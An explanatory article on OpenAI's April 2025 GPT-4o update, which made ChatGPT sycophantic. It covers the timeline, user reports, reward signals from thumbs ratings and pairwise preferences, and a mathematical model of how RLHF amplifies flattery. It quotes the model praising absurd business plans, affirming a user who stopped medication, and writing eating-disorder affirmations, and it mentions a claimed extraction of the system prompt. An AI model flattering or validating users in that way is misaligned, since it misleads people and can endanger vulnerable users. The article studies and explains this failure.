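# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update: user approval as a training target

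## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people. It praised absurd business ideas and congratulated users who said they had stopped taking their medication. Complaints spread over the weekend of 26 and 27 April, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that users had a point. By the evening of Tuesday 29 April, the company had restored an older version for everyone.

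AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them, through flattery, agreement or validation, when honesty or the users' own interests call for something else. The concern predates ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, traces it back to 2021, when the research analyst Ajeya Cotra divided possible AI models into "saints", "schemers" and "sycophants", which tell users what they want to hear. By 2022 Anthropic, a rival developer, was publishing research on sycophancy in its own models.

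The April update stands out for its reach and for how much OpenAI disclosed afterwards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement of 29 April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it gave no figure for how many of them used the updated model before it was withdrawn. In a longer statement on 2 May, OpenAI described how it trains, tests and releases its chat models. It also said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery, though how much is in dispute. The episode is therefore relevant to a general fear that developers will train AI systems on whatever is easy to measure and get something other than what people want.

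### From release to withdrawal

Most of the timeline comes from that second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the version was called HH internally. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for that investigation.

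OpenAI told the public little about what had changed. Altman wrote on X on the Friday that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI claimed better "vibes", formatting and intuition for what users need, and shared no benchmark scores because such improvements are hard to quantify. The update went only to ChatGPT, so outside developers could not yet use it through OpenAI's programming interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives more details from a report of 26 April: OpenAI had adjusted when and how the model saves memories about a user, improved its science and mathematics, and wanted it to steer conversations towards "productive results". OpenAI published no detailed changelog, which it later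 counted among its mistakes. It explained that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

The company spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback. By the time The Decoder wrote its first report, Altman had already admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for praising heavily). On Sunday 27 April he posted that the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that fixes would come "asap". He was referring to more than the April update, and the version before it was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date the decision to withdraw HH to the same Sunday.

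OpenAI released its first repair late that night by changing the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company places ahead of a conversation and that users normally do not see. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced the "first fix" on X on Monday. In his post, which appears in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), he partly blamed the original system message, which he said had "unintended behavior effects". In its statement of 2 May, OpenAI described the prompt change as a quick way to soften the problem but looked for the cause in training. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed to an instruction in the old prompt to "match the user's vibe" and guessed that OpenAI had deleted it, though OpenAI did not confirm this.

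OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday 28 April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. Replacing the model took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quotes Altman's Tuesday post that the update was "100% rolled back" for free users, and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

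Accounts differ on which older version OpenAI restored. OpenAI called it only "the previous GPT‑4o version". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that it was the late March update, which staff called GG, and that OpenAI chose it to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. DeepLearning.AI's article names a version from November 2024. The Times account is more likely, because it draws on interviews with people inside the company and fits the word "previous", since OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in March. Willison (2025) recorded that update on 27 March, when OpenAI advertised it as better at following detailed instructions and at hard technical problems, with "improved intuition and creativity" and fewer emojis.

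OpenAI published two statements about the fault, and the second described a wider range of problems. On 29 April the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", so that the model leaned towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It said such answers could be uncomfortable or unsettling and could cause distress. On 2 May OpenAI wrote that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions, and it raised safety concerns, including mental health and emotional over-reliance. It added that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

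### What users saw

Nearly all the famous examples began as screenshots on X or Reddit. Screenshots are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves, because they can be forged, and even a genuine one may leave out things that shaped the reply, such as the earlier conversation or the user's saved memories and custom instructions. The best-known cases are therefore worth going through one at a time.

In the mildest example, a user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the exchange without saying how they confirmed it. The reply is not very damning taken alone, since many polite people would say the same.

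A second business idea drew much stronger praise. A Reddit user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick" and posted both ChatGPT's answer and the prompt behind it. The part of the answer that Willison reproduces called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "genius", praised the poster's thinking on safety and marketing, and described the real product as "a feeling". According to the poster's summary, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture. The text comes from the user, but other people could try the published prompt themselves.

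The replies about medication are more serious, and their origins are less clear. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) cites Reddit posters who compared the answers ChatGPT gave people who said they had stopped taking their medicines. One answer included "I honor your journey". In a different screenshot, the user also reported hearing radio signals, and GPT-4o answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". VentureBeat attributes a similar message, about stopping medication and leaving one's family, to an X account that comments on AI safety. It calls the message an "example prompt", which suggests that somebody wrote it to test the model. It is still a fair test, because the model receives the same words whether the user is ill or pretending.

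Del Valle reports for The Verge, in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman*, that an editor there entered the text about medication and radio signals and got a "more measured" response. The difference may be due to chance, since a chat model picks its words partly at random and can give a warm reply and then a sober one to the same prompt. The original poster may have had memories or instructions in place that the editor lacked, or the editor may have tried it after OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night (Del Valle gives no time for the test). The screenshot could still be genuine, but it should not be read as the model's standard reply to such a message. A collection of the worst answers that people chose to share cannot show how common those answers were.

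In the eating-disorder case, a user pretending to have the illness as a test told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this state. The model supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". DeepLearning.AI's article credits the example to the news organisation Bloomberg. Unlike in the other cases, the user asked outright for harmful text, and the model's failure was providing it.

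Other examples that circulated were less well supported. Nolan and Del Valle describe a screenshot in which a user said they felt like "god" and a "prophet" and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary for policymakers, repeats a report that ChatGPT had supported plans for terrorism, but identifies it as an allegation.

OpenAI stated that the update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". The company had the usage data and had strong commercial reasons to play the matter down, so the case that the model had changed does not depend on these screenshots. They show what the sycophancy looked like at the extreme.

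Public reaction was quick and mostly scornful. On OpenAI's user forum, someone started a thread titled *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* and listed Reddit posts that had risen to the top within twelve hours. One poster asked whether ChatGPT was "love bombing" them. Another said that the model had begun treating them as a prophet in fewer than six messages and called this dangerous. The phrase "most misaligned model", meaning the one furthest from what its makers and users intend, appeared on both Reddit and X. The writer Tim Urban posted that he had given the model some chapters of a manuscript and now felt like Mark Twain. When one user complained to ChatGPT about the flattery, the reply confirmed the problem and praised the user for noticing it, which it said showed more self-awareness than most people have.

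Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, offered an explanation before OpenAI did. Nolan quotes her guess that this was "a New Coke phenomenon", after the reformulated Coca-Cola of 1985 that people liked in taste tests but rejected in the shops. Piper reasoned that a more flattering answer probably wins when a person compares two answers side by side, but that people come to hate the flattery once it is in every answer. On 2 May, OpenAI confirmed part of her premise when it said that users in its trials had liked the new model.

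### How OpenAI makes and adjusts a chat model

Developers first train a model such as GPT-4o on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant that answers questions.

Everything after that is post-training, which OpenAI's statement of 2 May divides into two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, until it answers in roughly that manner. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them and changes the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI repeats this across a great many prompts, and the scores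 are the only feedback the model receives on what to improve.

Such a score is a reward signal, and OpenAI uses several at once. It says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The signals carry different weights, and OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. Changing the weights can change which answer scores best. A blunt, accurate review of a business plan may score best when correctness counts for most, but lose to a warm, vague one when users' liking counts for more. OpenAI says its "primary reward signal" had been holding sycophancy in check, but doesn't describe what goes into that signal. The April update added a user-feedback signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

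Training needs scores for answers that the model has just written and no user has rated. Developers usually get these scores from a reward model, a second model that learns from past ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to predict how people would rate a new answer. Its predictions serve as the reward signal. OpenAI did not explain how it turned users' thumbs ratings into scores, but it probably used a predictor of this kind.

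Ratings of this sort are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. OpenAI wants answers that serve the user, but what it can count is clicks. The two often go together, and OpenAI reasonably points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, users can also approve of answers that don't serve them. Someone who asks about a business plan can rate the reply within seconds but may need a year to find out whether the advice was any good.

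Before it releases a new version, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts (offline evaluations), checks safety, and has experienced staff talk to the model in what it informally calls "vibe checks". It also runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April, some of the staff testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

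This machinery runs often. Between GPT-4o's arrival in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the statement of May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one it typically tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into a single model and evaluates that. ChatGPT users could thus find themselves talking to a differently trained model under an unchanged name. (GPT-4o itself is now gone from the product; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record its retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.)

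Rewriting the system prompt changes only the text that the model reads before the user's message, not the trained model. That is why OpenAI could push a new prompt late on Sunday night, while swapping the model took until Tuesday.

### OpenAI's written rule against flattery

OpenAI's reward signals are supposed to reflect the rules in its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI introduced the document in May 2024 and published a major revision in February 2025, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced. The version current at the time of the update is dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the rollout.

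Much of the document covers whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI (2025) ranks its own platform-level rules first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users, and last a set of guidelines that context alone can override. System messages from OpenAI have the top rank, so a line in one about matching the user's vibe had more formal authority than anything the user typed.

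The Spec explicitly said that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", in a passage that both Nolan and Georgetown Law quote. Under the Spec, when a question has a factual answer, the facts in the reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If the user adds an opinion, the assistant may acknowledge it or ask about it, but should not change its position merely to agree. When the question is a matter of judgement, such as a request to critique somebody's work, the assistant should give constructive feedback and act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The reply about the Reddit user's novelty business very clearly violated that last instruction.

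The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes the same sounding-board passage from the February revision and presents it as a response to complaints that ChatGPT was too agreeable. OpenAI had therefore identified the problem and published an instruction against it about ten weeks before it shipped the update.

OpenAI acknowledged in the April version of the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The company has to train its models to follow the rules it publishes, and the Spec was one of several considerations in that training, along with whether users liked the answers.

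## What in the training made the model flatter its users?

OpenAI gave its fullest answer in a few sentences of its 2 May statement. It had prepared several candidate improvements for the April update, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each "had looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have played a part in "tipping the scales on sycophancy" once they were combined.

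OpenAI believed that the changes together, including the new thumbs signal, had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". It thought the thumbs signal had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.

OpenAI's explanation is more cautious than the popular claim that training on thumbs-ups made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI gave the thumbs signal as one example among several changes, and it hedged each step with "may", "believe" or "likely". An extra reward signal can dilute an existing one by giving the model a second way to score well. It's less clear from OpenAI's explanation how memory or fresher data would do the same, because neither is a reward signal. One guess is that the new data contained conversations that scored badly on the primary signal.

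Engineers usually settle this kind of question with an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one ingredient and compare the results. OpenAI could have done something similar, because it typically tests each adjustment separately before combining them. If the version with only the thumbs signal had flattered people nearly as much as the full update, that signal would be the main cause. If none of the single-change versions had flattered much, the combination would be at fault. OpenAI published no such comparison with its statement, nor did it give the weights of its signals or the underlying data. It called its assessment early, which is fair given that it was writing four days after it began the rollback.

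### Was training on users' ratings new?

OpenAI's two statements don't quite agree on whether training on thumbs ratings was new. On 29 April OpenAI described the ratings as one of the user signals it normally uses to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. Three days later it said the April update had added them. Willison took the second statement to mean that OpenAI had trained on the ratings for the first time, which surprised him because the company had been collecting them for a couple of years.

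The statements also differ on what was wrong with the feedback. On 29 April OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which implies that user approval is a reasonable target if measured over a long enough period. On 2 May it put more emphasis on the balance between training signals.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also mentioned balance when discussing the incident in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), a July episode of the company's podcast. He described a "very complicated mix of reward models" and said that OpenAI trains the model to answer in ways that would "elicit more thumbs up". He said this training can make a model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". Chen described the training in the present tense, two months after the rollback, and gave no figures for how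 it had been balanced.

These versions may be compatible. OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings less directly before April, for instance to choose example conversations for fine-tuning, and made them a separate reward signal only in April. That would fit everything the company has said about the ratings, but it has not confirmed this.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a blunter explanation in the Times. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that "the culprit" was the excessive weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. The reporters had good access to staff, and their account matches Chen's remark about balance. But they paraphrase the explanation in one sentence and don't specify whether "liked" refers to a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or both. Their report suggests that people inside the company thought user approval had counted for too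 much, but it doesn't show that the other changes were harmless.

### LUPO and the pursuit of user preference

A December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, gave a longer history. People involved in training told the reporters that GPT-4o was so popular with the public largely because OpenAI had trained it on users' choices between answers. ChatGPT would show a user two responses to the same message and ask which was better, millions of times a day. OpenAI turned the results into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

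LUPO in effect produced a reward model that favored the kinds of answers ChatGPT's users tended to pick. Someone who worked on GPT-4o said a developer could then put such a model into the training algorithm and "max out the score".

OpenAI also judged its models by side-by-side comparisons, which fed an internal measure known as the "win rate", presumably the share of match-ups that a model won. It closely watched LM Arena too, a public website where anyone can put one question to two models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o topped the site's leaderboard after its release in May 2024. The late March 2025 version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5, as Willison noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025).

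The Journal reported, citing people who worked on GPT-4o, that before the model's release, versions OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet when OpenAI placed one of these versions anonymously on LM Arena, it performed far better than they expected. Training on users' choices had thus made the model more popular without making it much more capable on those tests. This does not prove that the model had learned to flatter, because people may also prefer tidy formatting, a friendlier tone or a shorter reply, none of which a science test would measure.

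Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. The reporters do not say who gave the warnings, when, or whether they mentioned flattery. OpenAI's engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates because the model was so successful. One person who worked on it called the effect on daily use a "wow" bump.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution, but OpenAI's response is consistent with it. The company told the reporters that it had since adjusted its training to keep user-feedback signals from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said it balances such feedback with expert review.

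LUPO would help to explain why GPT-4o was flattering people before the April update. The thumbs signal cannot explain this if OpenAI introduced it only in that update. There is decent evidence that the problem predates the update. Altman complained about the "last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March he and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. In *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, the technology writer Alberto Romero (2025) also recalls seeing complaints about flattery build up before the release and rise steeply after it. Most likely, OpenAI had been pushing GPT-4o towards user preference for about a year, and the April changes pushed it noticeably further.

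The Journal's reporting also makes OpenAI's explanation harder to interpret. The company says its primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, but it has never said whether LUPO was part of that signal. If it was, the signal restraining sycophancy was based partly on what users liked. If LUPO was separate, the primary signal was already competing with one form of user approval before OpenAI added the thumbs signal.

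The way OpenAI chose among versions of the model could also have encouraged flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many variants of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then tested these on some users. One variant, HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Choosing the variant users like best favours flattery for the same reason that training on approval does, but choosing among a handful of models has a much weaker effect than reinforcement learning over a great many answers.

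### Who gives the rating

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, offered a more technical guess in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), two days after OpenAI's second statement. He inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on individual answers. A standard reward model instead learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has chosen one over the other. Lambert called OpenAI's apparent approach unusual but perfectly possible, and thought the resulting reward model had probably "proved too easy to over-optimize against". Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so hard that it keeps rising while what it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

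Single clicks are probably a poorer signal than comparisons between two answers. In a comparison, the question and the person are the same for both answers, so the choice has to reflect some difference between the answers. With separate clicks, the question, the person and the person's mood all vary, so a thumbs-up might mean that the answer was excellent, or that the user had asked something easy and was in a good mood. Only some users click at all, and they may not be typical. Lambert understood that people press thumbs-down in frustration, but had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. He suspected that regular thumbs-up use is associated with answers that bait people into further engagement.

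Lambert also claimed that reinforcement learning with several rewards will "always hillclimb on the simplest one", meaning that the model will improve on whichever score is easiest to raise. "Always" is too strong, because the result also depends on how much each score counts. But if praising a business plan is easier than assessing it correctly, training that rewards both will still tend to push the model towards praise.

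LUPO weakens any explanation that rests mainly on single ratings, because it used pairs and the Journal's reporters still name the shift to user feedback as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Kelsey Piper's guess about New Coke also concerned people comparing two answers side by side. A better-designed comparison removes some noise from the data, but if users prefer the flattering answer, the data will reflect that preference more accurately.

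Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called it "important and understudied" whether the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Schulman thought sycophancy probably results when one person does both, especially when that person is the user.

Someone who asks about their own plan, like the Reddit user with the novelty business, has a stake in the verdict, and a harsh review is unpleasant to read even if it is right. Training on that person's rating therefore rewards the model for sparing their feelings. The incentive is weaker when a hired rater judges the same review, because the rater has no stake in the plan, though raters have biases of their own and often know less about what the user needed.

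Schulman's condition holds for both the thumbs signal and LUPO, since users judge replies to their own messages in each case. His hypothesis therefore doesn't depend on which of them did more damage, which makes it seem more useful than Lambert's. It is still a hypothesis, and Schulman offered it as one. To test it properly, a developer would have to train two models on the same prompts and answers, one with ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and one with ratings from other people.

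### The system prompt, memory and deliberate flattery

People suspected the system prompt early on, partly because McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had pointed to it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing the prompt before and after OpenAI changed it. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference, "match the user's vibe" and show genuine curiosity. OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

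The deleted instruction to match the user's vibe is a poor explanation for the flattery, though it could plausibly encourage agreement and some people blamed it. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction that predates the update can't by itself explain why the model's behaviour changed. At most, the newly trained model may have followed it more closely. The success of the quick fix is also weak evidence for this explanation, because an explicit ban on flattery could reduce it whatever the cause.

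OpenAI seems to have kept the new wording after it restored the older model. *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025), a copy of the prompt that somebody posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, is dated 6 May and still contains "Engage warmly yet honestly". Such copies can be unreliable, and the poster notes that ChatGPT gave generic replies and then a made-up set of instructions before it produced the supposed original. But the phrase matches the one that Pliny extracted, which makes the copy more credible. If it is genuine, ChatGPT's prompt in early May differed from its prompt in early April even though OpenAI had gone back to an earlier model, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of the training.

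Memory is harder to rule out. ChatGPT can draw on facts it has stored about a user, and the April update had altered this feature. OpenAI said on 2 May that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Lambert points out that this is difficult to test. Memory may combine stored facts, custom instructions and searches through old conversations, so a developer would need to invent many artificial users with different histories. Memory may well have contributed to the flattery in some extreme screenshots, but probably not to the general change, unless OpenAI's finding was wrong. OpenAI did not publish a comparison between users with the feature on and off, which would have helped to check that finding.

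The remaining suspicion is that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter its users. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive who had run its Bing search engine, claimed that ChatGPT's flattery was deliberate and came from reinforcement learning on human feedback, because people are extremely sensitive to honest descriptions of their own personality. Romero quotes him as saying that people take such honesty "as someone insulting you". Romero concluded that the sycophancy was partly intentional, and that OpenAI's mistake was to make it too obvious.

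Parakhin's remark has some value because he has industry experience. But he had worked at Microsoft and was speaking about ChatGPT in general, so his remark doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI chose to make the April version more flattering. Romero himself saw no sign of intent in the old system prompt, and OpenAI's published rules forbade flattery.

Lambert took the opposite view and called the episode a "simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He wrote that the people who shape models' behaviour at the leading laboratories had told him that user retention was nowhere near their concerns. That may be true of those researchers, but it doesn't seem true of OpenAI as a whole. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the podcast with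 Chen that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent but does care about long-term retention, which he regards as a sign of value.

OpenAI said on 29 April that it had set out to improve the model's default personality and make it feel "more intuitive and effective". One explanation for the flattery is that OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT and return to it, and trained and selected models accordingly. That process could produce flattery even if nobody intended it.

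### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI has admitted that the April update included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the updated model was more sycophantic. Its research chief also said publicly that OpenAI routinely trained its models on user feedback.

The main cause was probably that training gave too much weight to user approval, though this is not proven. OpenAI's statement, Chen's remarks and the reporting in the Times and the Journal all support this explanation. These sources are not fully independent, because they all rely on people who worked at OpenAI, some of whom may have been repeating the same internal conclusion. The prompt was probably a minor influence at most, and there is no good evidence that anyone planned the flattery.

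Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the change came from the thumbs signal, from LUPO or from the way the April changes interacted. Outside researchers had little chance to find out. Developers could test the March version systematically through OpenAI's API, but Neowin reported that the April version was available only in ChatGPT at launch, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Even full access to the finished model would not have shown how heavily OpenAI weighted each signal. Outsiders would need OpenAI to publish its training records or the results for the single-change versions.

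## How can one extra approval signal change a model's behaviour so much?

OpenAI keeps the weights of its reward signals private, but the mathematics of this kind of training is public. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training turns small differences in score into large differences in how often the model gives each kind of answer. A new signal can therefore change behaviour a great deal by shifting the scores a little.

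### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt, x, and every answer, y, that the model might give to it. The starting model gives each answer with some probability, written π_base(y | x), and the reward signal gives each answer a score, r(x, y). Training looks for new probabilities, π(y | x), that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

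The symbol E means an average, so the first part is the average score of the new model's answers. The second part is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time.

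β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β shrinks the penalty, which lets the model move further to get a high score.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and e is about 2.718. It then divides each result by Z, the sum of the results for all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^β, which is about 7.4 when β is 2 and 55 when β is 4.

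### A worked example with two signals

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people ask a model about weak business plans, and the starting model flatters them in 20% of its answers and is candid in the other 80%. A primary signal scores candid answers 1 point higher, while a user signal scores flattering answers 1.8 points higher. The developer gives the user signal a weight of w and the primary signal the remaining 1 − w. In the combined score, flattery then leads by

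1.8w − (1 − w) = 2.8w − 1.

With the primary signal alone, w is 0 and the lead is −1, so candour is ahead. The odds of flattery start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. At β = 2, training multiplies them by e^(−2), or 0.135, which gives 0.034. As a share, that is 0.034 / 1.034, or 3.3%. The same steps give the other rows.

| Weight on user signal | β | Flattery's lead | Odds after training | Share of flattering answers |
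|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | −1.00 | 0.25 × e^(−2.00) = 0.034 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 2 | −0.44 | 0.25 × e^(−0.88) = 0.104 | 9.4% |
| 50% | 2 | +0.40 | 0.25 × e^(0.80) = 0.556 | 35.7% |
| 50% | 4 | +0.40 | 0.25 × e^(1.60) = 1.238 | 55.3% |

At a weight of 20%, the combined score still favours candour, yet flattery is almost three times as common as it was with the primary signal alone. This fits OpenAI's belief that the April changes weakened a signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A developer can get much more flattery just by weakening the penalty for it, even if training still penalises it on balance.

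The combined score favours flattery once the weight on the user signal, w, exceeds about 36%, the point where 2.8w = 1. Training harder increases flattery above that weight but makes the model more candid below it. For example, with a 20% weight, raising β from 2 to 4 cuts flattery from 9.4% to 4.1%.

The developer could also leave the primary signal at full strength and add the user signal at half strength. Flattery's lead would then be −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and its share would rise from 3.3% to 17%.

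Repeated training has a cumulative effect. Two rounds at β = 2, with the second starting from the model the first produced, give exactly the same result as one round at β = 4. This could matter for a product updated several times a year, if each update builds on the last and uses similar signals. OpenAI has not said whether its GPT-4o updates worked that way.

### When training increases sycophancy

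Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers any behaviour that one can detect in an answer. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{share after training} - \text{share before} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The subscript means that the covariance is over the starting model's answers. So training will make flattering answers more common if they tend to have higher values of e^(βr) among those answers, and less common if they tend to have lower values.

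If a behaviour is either present or absent, and a share p of the starting model's answers show it, the covariance is p(1 − p) times a difference: the average of e^(βr) among answers that show the behaviour minus the average among those that don't. When the starting model almost never flatters, p(1 − p) is tiny. If flattery in the worked example started at 1% instead of 20%, a 50% weight and β = 2 would raise it only to 2.2%. The same reward signal can therefore increase flattery much more in a model that already tends to flatter. This matters for GPT-4o because users were complaining about its flattery before April.

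When β is small, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference in average score. With 50% weight on the user signal, that gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4, a rise of 12.8 percentage points. The exact rise is 15.7 points, so the approximation isn't bad even at β = 2.

This simple test compares only average scores, so it can fail under stronger optimisation, when exponential weighting heavily favours the highest scores. Suppose every candid answer scores 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Flattering answers average only 0.5, so the test predicts that their share will fall. At β = 0.2 it does, from 20% to 19.3%. At β = 2 it rises to almost 99%, because the rare answers that score 5 receive nearly all the weight.

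### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation can amplify a bias in the scores, but in this analysis it doesn't create one. The bias comes from the people who judge the answers. To turn raters' choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, and the score difference that explains them is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.4. That is the same lead that took flattery from 20% to 35.7% in the worked example, so a fairly mild preference among raters can be enough. (The invented 1.8-point lead on the user signal would require people to choose flattery 86% of the time, which is a strong preference.)

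Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create a gap in reward between the two kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias by averaging the log-odds over these mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly and the developer has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the model fits imperfectly, the bias still predicts which kind of answer gets the higher mean reward, as long as the bias is large enough compared with the error.

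Averaging log-odds can produce a reward that favours correction even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average score is slightly lower than correction's because the tenth answer's very low score outweighs the small advantage of the other nine. A developer therefore can't tell from the overall win rate which way the reward is biased.

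The relevant bias is towards whatever the user believes, rather than towards one side of a debate. Raters may reward agreement with a user who thinks climate change is a hoax and also with one who thinks it is real. Collecting data from both camps would not remove this bias, because both sets of prompts would train the reward model to score agreement highly.

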